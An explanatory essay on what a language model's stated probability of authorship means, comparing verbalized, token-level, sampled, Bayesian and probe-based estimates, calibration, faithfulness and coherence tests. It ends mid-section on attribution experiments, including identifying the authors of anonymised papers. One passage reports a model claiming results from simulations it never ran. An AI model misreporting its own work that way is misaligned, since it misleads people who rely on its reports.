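# Asking Language Models for Probabilities About Who Wrote a Text

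## The question put to the model and the numbers that could answer it

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text. *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution* (Hu, Zheng and Huang, 2024) traces the field to the early nineteenth century. Older methods mostly involved counting features of style, such as sentence length or the use of small common words, and comparing the counts with those of known writers. A large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can attempt the task when asked a plain question. Suppose a user gives a model an unsigned film review and one earlier review by each of three critics, A, B and C, and asks how likely each critic is to have written the unsigned one. The model replies "A 30%, B 60%, C 10%".

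Besides named people, the candidates can be groups that share a trait, as in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which deals with models' judgements of a writer's age. They can also include AI systems, as in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which has both people and AI models as possible sources and asks for a confidence with each answer. In a transcript with the names removed, the candidates are the speakers. Candidates can also be types of character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a single model adopt one persona after another, showed it texts it had written under other personas, and measured the probability that it would claim a text by answering "Me".

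In every version, the network generates the reply piece by piece like any other text, even though it looks like the result of a calculation. The "60%" might reflect a weighing of the three critics, or the network might only tend to write "60%" next to a favourite.

### Why predicting text involves the writer

The way developers train language models gives us reason to expect that the models internally weigh possible writers to some extent. During training, a model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, based on the text before it. Which tokens are likely depends on who is writing, so a model that picks up clues to the writer will predict better.

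Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both. Each article is a series of statements by one author, who is not identified. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that authors pick at random from the statements they believe. Now suppose an article opens with five statements from the first set. This rules out authors who believe only the second set. An author who believes both sets draws from the first only half the time, so an author who believes only the first set is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to have written this opening. The chance that the sixth statement comes from the second set is therefore about 1.5%. A network that ignored authorship and used the average over the whole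 encyclopedia would put it at 50%, and would have a higher training loss as a result.

Real text is much messier, and Andreas claims only that current models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the writer. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the bolder claim that who is writing is the strongest predictor of the next tokens. The argument requires only that who is writing sometimes affects the next tokens. Models can name some authors from the text alone, which suggests that they do pick up clues about the writer.

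Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea as a formula, in which the prediction is a mixture over the possible states of an unseen author. With only three possible writers it comes down to this:

P(next words | review) = P(next words | review, A) × P(A | review) + P(next words | review, B) × P(B | review) + P(next words | review, C) × P(C | review)

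Each term multiplies the probability that a critic would write a given continuation by the probability that this critic is the writer. The user asked for the second factor in each term. This formula doesn't by itself show that every good predictor already contains those factors and only has to report them.

That conclusion is too strong, because training rewards the network for correct predictions, and the same predictions can be split into writers and weights in many ways. Where A and B would continue a review identically, the prediction doesn't depend on how the weight is divided between them, so training doesn't reward the network for telling them apart. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dialogue system as maintaining a distribution over the characters it might be playing and narrowing it as the conversation goes on. It compares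 this to a game of twenty questions in which the system never settles on an object. If the system is asked to reveal the object and the reply is regenerated, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier answers equally well. The paper makes a similar reservation about its own account, which it offers as a way of describing behaviour, and takes no position on whether the network explicitly represents the characters.

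Chat models add a second gap. The mixture picture fits a base model, which has had only prediction training. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, gives the model one voice largely regardless of context, so the formula no longer describes it in any simple way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) see more continuity. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they describe the later training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the network learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. On either view, a chat model that answers the user's question is producing an assistant's remark about the review rather than continuing the review. Even if the network weighed the three critics while processing the text, learning to predict film reviews does not guarantee that the remark will reflect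 that weighing.

### Five numbers for one review

At least five quantities could count as "the model's probability" that B wrote the review. The figures below are invented to show how much these quantities can differ.

| Quantity (invented figures) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Token probability of the name, rescaled to the three candidates | 6% | 91% | 3% |
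| Sampling frequency over 20 runs | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Posterior from likelihoods, equal priors | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Probe reading | 45% | 40% | 15% |

A **verbalized probability** is the number that the model writes out. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes a probability given along with an answer from a rating of an answer that someone has proposed, and the film critic case adds a third format, a percentage for every candidate. The practical advantage of a verbalized probability is that any chat model can supply one. But nothing in generation forces the three percentages to add up to 100, or to shift as the rules of probability require when the background information changes. The number is also a single sample, so a second run might produce "B 50%".

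**Token probability.** Here the user asks only for the name, and the researcher reads from the network's output layer how probable each name is as the next thing written. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction, because the network cannot produce text without it. If a name spans several tokens, the researcher multiplies their probabilities. The same answer can also take many forms ("B", "critic B", "probably B"), and the probability of one form is only part of the probability of the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about another network's internal activity, includes one remedy for a fixed list of candidates, which is to insert each one as the answer, compute its probability,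 and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. The 91% in the table is rescaled this way. Strictly speaking, it is a probability about the next word of a reply, and experiments must test whether it also works as a probability about the writer.

**Sampling frequency.** The researcher asks the same question twenty times, with the usual randomness in generation switched on, and gets B 14 times, A five times and C once. If the model replies with only a name, these counts are little more than a rough estimate of the token probabilities, with different wordings pooled. The two measures differ when the model reasons before it answers. Each run then produces its own argument, and by the end of it the name may be nearly settled. A token probability read at that point reflects the model's confidence given that one argument, while the frequency averages over all the arguments the model might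 have written.

**Posterior from likelihoods.** Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that each critic wrote the review once it has been read. It combines the prior, which is that critic's probability before anyone reads the review, with the likelihood, which is the probability of this exact review if that critic wrote it. Each critic's prior is multiplied by the likelihood, and the products are divided by their total so that the posteriors sum to one. If the likelihoods for A, B and C are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, equal priors give posteriors of 69%, 23% and 8%, as in the table. If B writes most of the magazine's unsigned reviews and the priors are 20%, 70% and 10%, the same likelihoods give 45%, 52.5% and 2.5%, making B more probable than A.

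Hu and colleagues compute likelihoods from the language model's token probabilities instead of asking it who wrote the text. They build a prompt from a known text by one candidate author and a line announcing another text by the same person, append the unsigned text, and add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. They repeat this for each candidate, assume equal priors, and pick the author with the highest total. In their worked example, with two film reviewers, the totals are −958.41 and −964.51. The difference of 6.1 in natural logarithms corresponds to odds of about 446 to 1, or a posterior of 99.8%. Small differences per word add up over a whole review, so this method can easily give near-certainty where a chat model would write "60%".

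That near-certainty depends on its assumptions. One is that the known text is enough to establish how its author writes, and a single review may well not be enough. If a sample happens to discuss a similar film, that may raise the score for reasons unrelated to style. The likelihood also depends on which model computes it. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on a given author's works and testing how well it predicts other texts. Those likelihoods come from the specially trained models and may have no bearing on what happens inside a chat model that wrote "B 60%".

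**Probe reading.** As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from them. For the three critics, a researcher would run many reviews of known authorship through the network, record the activations, train the probe to predict the critic, and then apply it to the unsigned review. Andreas did this for the toy encyclopedia, fitting a linear probe to the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article to recover the type of author. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but its percentages partly reflect the examples used to train it. It can also pick up information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the network's output. Andreas therefore also set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author and looked at what it generated.

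In the invented case, the verbalized probability, the token probability and the sampling frequency all favour B, while the posterior and the probe favour A. The five procedures can disagree like this without any arithmetic error because they measure different things.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

One way to judge stated probabilities is to compare them with who actually wrote the texts. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single review cannot show whether "B 60%" was well calibrated.

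The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 60% confidence on 60 of them and gets 30 right, a gap of 10 points. It states 90% on the other 40 and gets 34 right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, or 0.08. The result depends on how the answers are grouped, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their grouping.

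A more serious flaw of ECE is that it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The imaginary model was right 64 times in 100. Had it written "64%" every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been useless for telling good answers from bad. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant "64%" scores 0.5, which is chance, and the original answers score about 0.68. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so adding ten points to every confidence would ruin the model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

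Neither measure takes the model's own uncertainty into account. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that verbalized confidence mixes two questions: whether the model internally registers that it is uncertain, and whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. The second is the question of faithfulness. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithfulness as one minus the gap between a claim's decisiveness and the model's intrinsic confidence in it, averaged over the claims in a response. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. The paper estimates intrinsic confidence by sampling 20 more answers and taking the share that do not contradict the claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls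 the same property "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it sharply from calibration against the facts.

If the model states a percentage instead of expressing its confidence in words, "B 60%" scores 0.90 against a sampling frequency of 70% and 0.63 against the 23% posterior. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which internal measure it was computed against. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the possibility that models have no single uncertainty signal that all the estimators would agree on.

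A model can be well calibrated and still unfaithful. Suppose it writes "60%" beside every name it gives. On half of the reviews, it gives the same name in all 20 repeated runs and is right 80% of the time. On the other half, its chosen name comes up in only 8 of 20 runs and is right 40% of the time. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its average faithfulness is 0.70, because it writes "60%" both when its answers never vary and when they vary widely. A model can also be perfectly faithful and badly calibrated, for example if it names the same wrong critic in every run and writes "100%".

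*Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, treats calibration as a kind of self-description in which the model forecasts how often it will answer a given question correctly. The film critic case shows how this forecast differs from faithful confidence. The model names B in 14 of 20 runs and A in five. If A is the true author, the correct forecast of its success rate on this review is 25%, while the faithful confidence for the answer "B" is 70%.

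## What a stated probability must satisfy to be a posterior

Suppose the three film critics write different shares of the magazine's unsigned reviews: A writes half of them, B 30% and C 20%. These shares are the priors. One unsigned review contains an unusual phrase that appears in 2% of A's reviews, 6% of B's and 1% of C's, and nothing else in it helps to tell the critics apart. Written as a formula, Bayes' rule is:

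P(critic | review) = P(review | critic) × P(critic) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the critics)

| Critic | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.067 |

The products add up to 0.030, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. B is more probable even though A writes more of the reviews. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result, so the rule works just as well with the tiny probabilities of a complete review.

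A language model given this review and background might write "A 33%, B 60%, C 7%". With a real review, nobody could give the user the likelihoods needed to check that answer. But Bayes' rule also requires certain relations between a model's answers to different questions, and a researcher can check those relations without knowing who wrote any of the texts.

### Relations that the answers must obey

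The three probabilities must sum to one, whether the model gives them together or answers a separate question about each critic.

If the user then learns that C was abroad and can't have written the review, the odds of B to A should stay at 0.600 ÷ 0.333 = 1.8. The new posteriors are 64.3% for B and 35.7% for A. A model that added all of C's 7 percentage points to B's probability would break the rule.

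Suppose the same critic wrote a second unsigned review, which opens with a line of dialogue. B opens 60% of reviews that way, and A and C 30%. This opening is twice as likely under B as under A, so the odds of B over A double to 3.6 and B's posterior rises to 75%. This assumes that the two clues are independent given the author: once we know who the critic is, the phrase in the first review doesn't help predict how the second one opens. If the second passage repeated the first, doubling the odds would count one clue twice. The order of the passages doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in either order.

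Changing the base rate should also change the answer by a definite amount. If the magazine had shared its unsigned reviews equally among the critics, the prior odds of B to A would be 1 instead of 0.6. The wording of the first review would be the same, so the likelihood ratio would still be 3. The posterior odds would then be 3 instead of 1.8, and the posteriors would be 22% for A, 67% for B and 11% for the third critic.

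The last relation concerns evidence the model hasn't yet received. Before the second review is revealed, the probability that it begins with dialogue is 0.333 × 0.3 + 0.600 × 0.6 + 0.067 × 0.3 = 0.48. If it does, B's probability rises to 75%. If it doesn't, B's probability falls to 46.2%. The average of these, weighted by 0.48 and 0.52, is 60%, which is B's current probability. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It requires the current probability to equal the expected value of the probability after the new evidence.

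A set of numbers must be coherent to be a posterior, but a coherent posterior can still be inaccurate. For example, a model could pass all of these tests and still overestimate how often critic B uses the phrase.

### What happened when researchers ran such tests

Most of the general evidence comes from forecasts, invented puzzles and everyday situations rather than authorship. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For instance, separate prompts asked for the probability of rain, of cold without rain, and of rain or cold. The first two should add up to the third. The models failed such checks in the same systematic way people do, and their probabilities for the parts tended to add up to more than the whole. Larger models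 in each family were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

A pull towards 50% in every answer would produce this pattern. If we move each critic's posterior a fifth of the way towards 50%, we get 37%, 58% and 15%, which add up to 110%. Zhu and Griffiths favour explaining the pull by a prior over probabilities themselves, but they acknowledge that a simpler explanation based on random noise fits their results equally well.

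Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for incoherent probabilities by constructing bets. If exactly one of two events must happen, someone who gives them probabilities of 60% and 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together always pay $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever stated probabilities break the basic axioms. When the researchers asked about related forecasting events in separate chats, for almost every combination of model and axiom, over half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. But in a single chat the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it can make later numbers fit them, so agreement across separate chats is better evidence of a stable underlying distribution.

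Newer models give more consistent probabilities across separate calls, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and had them infer something hidden, such as whether a source was careful. Potash used separate calls to get the probability of an outcome, the probability of each hidden state, and the probability of the outcome given each state. The equivalent for the critics would be to ask directly how likely the second review is to open with dialogue and compare the reply with the 48% that the other answers imply.

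Every model's probabilities for the hidden states summed to within 0.02 of one at the median. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the implied ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Potash found larger inconsistencies that persisted after rewording, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 percentage points near the middle of the scale. These estimates come from 83 test cases and have wide margins of error.

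Gaps were close to zero when the question was a plain calculation with every number supplied, and largest when the evidence came in words such as "usually" and the outcome depended on several linked claims. Authorship questions look more like the harder questions, since the model has to supply its own likelihoods. Potash also found that answers with large gaps had between two and five times the error of answers with small ones. This makes the test useful when nobody knows the true author, but it doesn't tell the user which figure to trust, because the implied answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

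Filbry and colleagues also tested updating directly. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave the models the priors, the exact probability distributions and a series of experimental results. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors soon moved far from the correct ones. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior because they wrote out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule. On a harder version that called for simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, and it did well only when it could run code. Potash found no link between longer reasoning and better coherence, so the benefit may come from working through the problem, however briefly.

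In another experiment, the models played Twenty Questions about animals. The game had no official likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues checked each posterior against the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer. This task is closer to judging authorship, and it was harder. Even with reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

When there is no exact answer to compare with, researchers can still check the direction of an update. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of an everyday hypothesis before and after adding one sentence, using separate calls. For all 15 model configurations, the probabilities moved in the direction that human annotators had marked, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. The annotations give only a direction, so they can't be used to check whether the changes were the right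 size. Jhang also notes that a probability that starts at 100% cannot go higher.

Extreme answers can make a test of Bayes' rule almost uninformative. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the evidence has zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then puts the posterior at 0% or 100% whatever the prior. If a model claims that author A never uses a certain phrase, a single appearance of that phrase rules out A, regardless of what later passages contain.

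Results on sequences of evidence are less favourable. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports the probabilities of conviction that models gave over three rounds of a simulated case. In large models, these probabilities correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply, so the order of the evidence affected the answer. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not fix this.

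He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. In 51 of the 54 setups that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, beliefs that started higher tended to rise more. The effect was small at each step. On forecasting questions, a starting belief 10 points higher went with a change about 0.4 points higher. Setups with stronger violations also tended to make worse forecasts. However, a second model scored the beliefs by reading the reasoning, so the experiment didn't test probabilities that the first model stated itself. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found violations of the same property on simple synthetic data.

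### Scoring a stated distribution

Coherence tests compare a model's answers with each other. Comparing them with the truth requires a rule that turns a stated distribution and the actual author into a score. Some obvious rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is the probability the model gave to the true author. If the correct posterior over three candidates is 33%, 60% and 7%, a model that states it scores 0.47 on average, while a model that gives 100% to the most likely candidate scores 0.60.

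A proper scoring rule removes this incentive by giving the correct posterior the best expected score. The two most common are the log score and the Brier score. The log score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true author. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true author and 0 for everyone else. Lower scores are better on both. The table compares the correct posterior with a bolder forecast and an even split, and its last column averages the scores across the three cases, weighted by the correct posterior.

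| Forecast for A, B, C | Rule | A is the author | B is the author | C is the author | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 60%, 7% | Log | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2.71 | 0.85 |
| 8%, 90%, 2% | Log | 2.53 | 0.11 | 3.91 | 1.17 |
| Equal thirds | Log | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 33%, 60%, 7% | Brier | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| 8%, 90%, 2% | Brier | 1.66 | 0.02 | 1.78 | 0.68 |
| Equal thirds | Brier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

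If B is the author, the bold forecast scores best by a wide margin. But on average it scores worse than the correct posterior, and slightly worse than treating the three critics as equally likely. The log and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. If a forecast gives the true author 0%, the penalty is infinite under the log score but at most 2 under the Brier score.

Proper scores also avoid the flaw in expected calibration error that ranked a constant "64%" above the original model's mix of 60% and 90% in the earlier example of 100 answers. For confidence in a single answer, researchers usually define the Brier score as the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. By this definition, the original model scores 0.208 and the constant one 0.230. The original model does better because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

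### Rescaling a stated distribution

If a model's stated probabilities are consistently too extreme or not extreme enough, a researcher can try to correct them. A standard method for ordinary classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores, called logits, by a constant called the temperature. The softmax function then turns the scaled scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it.

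A chat model that writes "A 30%, B 60%, C 10%" has given probabilities, not logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Applying softmax to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26, even at a temperature of 1, which should change nothing. At that temperature, none of three candidates can end up above 58%, even one that the model gave 100%. The mistake also distorts the fitted temperature. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed flattening, but the best temperature after the mistaken softmax was 0.31, which sharpens.

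The solution is to take the logarithms of the stated probabilities before applying softmax. The logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and softmax recovers the original probabilities from them. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The researcher chooses the temperature using examples with known answers, often by minimizing the log score. Wang and colleagues reduced Mixtral's ECE on a six-way emotion task from 16.9% to 4.9% with a temperature of 1.75. Claude 3 Sonnet's probabilities were underconfident on film reviews, and a temperature of 0.64 reduced its ECE from 5.2% to 1.0%. These models are old, but the mathematics applies to any stated distribution.

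Zero has no finite logarithm, so probabilities of zero must be changed before rescaling. Filbry and colleagues raised any probability below one in a million to that level before comparing distributions, and the same fix works here. Rescaling also changes how much evidence shifts the odds. At a temperature of 2, odds of 1.8 shrink to 1.34, and a passage that should double the odds multiplies them by only 1.41. Probabilities that followed Bayes' rule for the given priors and likelihoods before rescaling would no longer do so.

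### Reporting on a text and continuing it

A more basic objection to treating "B 60%" as the network's posterior is that asking for a probability changes the context. The assistant is then commenting on the review rather than continuing it, so its answer need not equal the weights that the network would use to continue the review. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object more broadly, in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, that stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right. This is a position paper, and all three have ties to a company that promotes a different kind of model.

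When Zhu and Griffiths connect models' answers to Bayesian inference, they assume in a footnote that the models' stated probabilities match their underlying ones. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how models shift towards a user's opinion, treats stated probabilities only as outputs, without making this assumption.

Coherence tests can't show that a stated probability is the model's posterior. A reasoning model can write down priors and likelihoods and multiply them correctly. The result will satisfy Bayes' rule even if the model made up the likelihoods and would never use them to continue the text.

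A report can still carry information about the weights behind a continuation. The same network processes the review for both the report and the continuation, so any information it extracts about the writer could affect both outputs, though this has to be tested empirically.

In one possible experiment, a base model reads the first review without the critic's name and generates many second reviews by the same critic. Suppose that, when given the name, the model opens 60% of B's reviews with dialogue and 30% of A's and C's. If the mixture formula holds, the share of reviews generated without a name that open with dialogue should be 30% plus 0.3 times the weight on B. A share of 48% would imply a weight of 60% on B, and a share of 39% would imply a weight of 30%. The researcher could compare this weight with the stated probability over many reviews. The experiment couldn't separate A from C,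 because the model opens their reviews with dialogue equally often.

Texts that mislead the network, such as C's imitation of B, would give better evidence than a correlation between the two numbers. If the continuations wrongly favour B, we can check whether the stated probability also favours B to the same degree. A correlation alone would not be enough, because reviews that are obviously by B would raise both numbers even if the network produced the numbers by unrelated processes.

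Continuation weights may not follow Bayes' rule closely. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models on text such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is". They measured the token probabilities of names such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare with and without the first sentence. They also measured the probability of that sentence's content given each name, and compared the actual change in the odds with the change Bayes' rule requires.

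The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.74 for the listed models, and it was generally higher in larger models. But every model changed its odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, the average change was between 0.30 and 0.48 of the correct size. If a model's change after the unusual phrase were 0.48 of the correct size, the odds of B to A would go from 0.6 to about 1.0 instead of 1.8. These values may not apply to identifying a writer, because the largest model had only about 15 billion parameters and the task was to predict a speaker's favourite author. Still, if continuation weights behave like this, a stated answer that follows Bayes' rule exactly would misreport them.

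Another approach compares a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for a probability in one chat and a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model uses, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision shouldn't help to predict the truth. Decisions should also shift consistently as the probability rises.

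In the critics example, a researcher could collect the reviews for which a model writes "B 60%" and ask it in separate chats whether to print B's name on each one. If B wrote 75% of the reviews on which the model chose to print the name and 45% of the others, its decisions used information that the stated 60% didn't reflect. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions used such information in medical diagnosis tasks, though only a little in the strongest models. Passing both tests would show that the model acts like someone who holds the stated beliefs, but not that the network uses the same probabilities when it continues a text.

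Checking the stated numbers against the true authors can't settle this question, because a calibrated model need not be faithful. A model that wrote "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%" for every review would be perfectly calibrated as long as the critics wrote those shares of the reviews, even if its continuations depended on clues in the reviews.

Calibrating a model's stated probabilities can even make them less faithful. Suppose that, for reviews like the one in the main example, the network's continuation weights are 23% for A, 76% for B and 1% for C. Stated probabilities that match these weights are faithful but overconfident, because B writes only 60% of such reviews. Rescaling them with a temperature of 2 gives 33%, 60% and 7%. These are calibrated, but the probability for B is now 16 points below the network's weight.

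## Experiments with a fixed list of candidate authors

In closed-set attribution, the true writer is always on the list, so the accuracy of random guessing depends only on its length. In most of these experiments, researchers asked the model only for a name, so the results show how well models pick authors but very little about the probabilities they would assign.

### From pairs of reviews to lists of authors

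*Who Wrote it and Why?* (Hung, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of asking a model for a number. It covers authorship verification, the simpler task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. The researchers noticed that models restricted to "yes" or "no" answered "no" to most pairs, so they asked GPT-3.5 for a score from 0 to 1 instead, and told it that the answer "should reflect a moderate level of strictness in scoring".

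Strictness applies to grades rather than probabilities. A strict examiner and a lenient one can give the same essay different marks without either being wrong, but if two forecasters with the same evidence give 40% and 70%, at least one is wrong. So a score of 0.7 under this prompt isn't clearly a 70% probability.

The test set held 1,000 pairs of film reviews, and in about half the pairs both reviews were by the same author. The best cut-off for answering "same author" was between 0.2 and 0.3, whereas calibrated probabilities would have made it 0.5, which suggests that the scores ran low. A bigger problem was that the scores distinguished poorly between the two kinds of pair at any cut-off, with accuracy of 58.7% at 0.2 and 56.9% at 0.5. Adding two worked examples raised the best accuracy to 66.7%. But the examples also showed GPT-3.5 which numbers to write, because Hung and colleagues had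 GPT-4 write the reasoning in them to reach 0.9 for a shared author and 0.1 otherwise.

In one published reply, GPT-3.5 gave confidences of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 for five features, such as punctuation and vocabulary, and then an overall score of 0.7, which is close to their average. If the features were independent, and each alone moved even odds to the stated figure, Bayes' rule would combine them into odds of about 131 to 1, or 99%. Features of style overlap, so the correct figure would be lower, but several clues pointing the same way should normally give a higher probability than a typical one of them alone. Two prompts that didn't list any features produced scores of 0.3 and 0.2 for the same pair of reviews.

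Later verification experiments didn't always use the score. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) went back to asking for only a "yes" or "no", and OpenAI's o3-mini was right 89% of the time.

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) first tested pairs of texts, then lists of candidates. For the lists, they gave GPT-4 Turbo an unsigned text along with known writing by each of 10 or 20 people, and asked for an analysis and the author's ID. With 10 bloggers and no further guidance, it was right 37% of the time. When told to ignore the topic and look at features such as punctuation, humour and misspellings, it was right 87% of the time with 10 bloggers and 62.5% with 20. With the same prompt, it was right on emails from the energy company Enron 90% of the time with 10 candidates and 80%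 with 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 40% of the time with 10 bloggers.

These samples were very small. The 87% is 26 correct answers out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. Still, the gap between 11 and 26 correct answers from the same model on the same texts is large, which suggests that any probability GPT-4 Turbo gave for an author would have depended heavily on the wording of the request.

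In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the same collection of blogs. In one condition, the models saw the unsigned text and a list of labels for the candidates, but none of the candidates' known writing. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing.

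A prompt that doesn't connect any candidate label to a way of writing would be a good test of stated probabilities, because the correct posterior is an even split. If a model assigned 60% to one label, that would reflect a bias toward the label, since nothing in the text could justify it.

### Five names and a score for each

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked for a number for every candidate. In double-blind review, a journal or conference hides the authors' names from the reviewers. Gloire and Mitra wanted to know whether a language model could still tell who wrote a paper from its title and abstract alone.

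They collected more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. For each paper, they gave the model the title, the abstract and five shuffled names. In the main experiments, one name was the paper's last author and the other four were distractors, people who hadn't written it. They asked the model to rank the names from most to least likely and return them in JSON with a confidence score for each. The models were Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, both without web access.

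The model was given the candidates' names but no samples of their work. Anything it used about a candidate had to come from its training or from the name itself. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model can match a topic to researchers it has learned about, and the choice of distractors matters a great deal. Gloire and Mitra drew some distractors at random from many fields. They drew others from researchers who had written related papers, using the scholarly databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

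Qwen ranked the true author first for 68.5% of papers with random distractors and for 42.3% with same-field distractors from Semantic Scholar. Guessing would give 20%. Llama 3 reached 40.4% with the Semantic Scholar distractors and 37.0% with those from OpenAlex. When Llama 3 ranked the names without giving scores, it reached 40.1%, so writing the scores had almost no effect on how often the true author came first.

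Gloire and Mitra turned the scores into what they call suspect sets. A suspect set is built by adding candidates, starting with the highest score, until their total reaches a chosen threshold. In their example, five candidates receive 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 gives a set of two candidates (total 0.70), a threshold of 0.8 gives three (0.85), and a threshold of 0.9 gives four (0.95). The more a model concentrates its scores on a few names, the smaller the set. Recall is the share of papers for which the set includes the true author.

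### Whether the scores respond to difficulty

If a model's probabilities reflect how reliable its guesses are, it should spread them more widely when its guesses are less reliable, and its suspect sets should grow. Gloire and Mitra's published figures, when compared, suggest that this hardly happened, although they argue that it did. The table shows Qwen's average set sizes and recall with both kinds of distractors, next to the set sizes implied by the example scores above.

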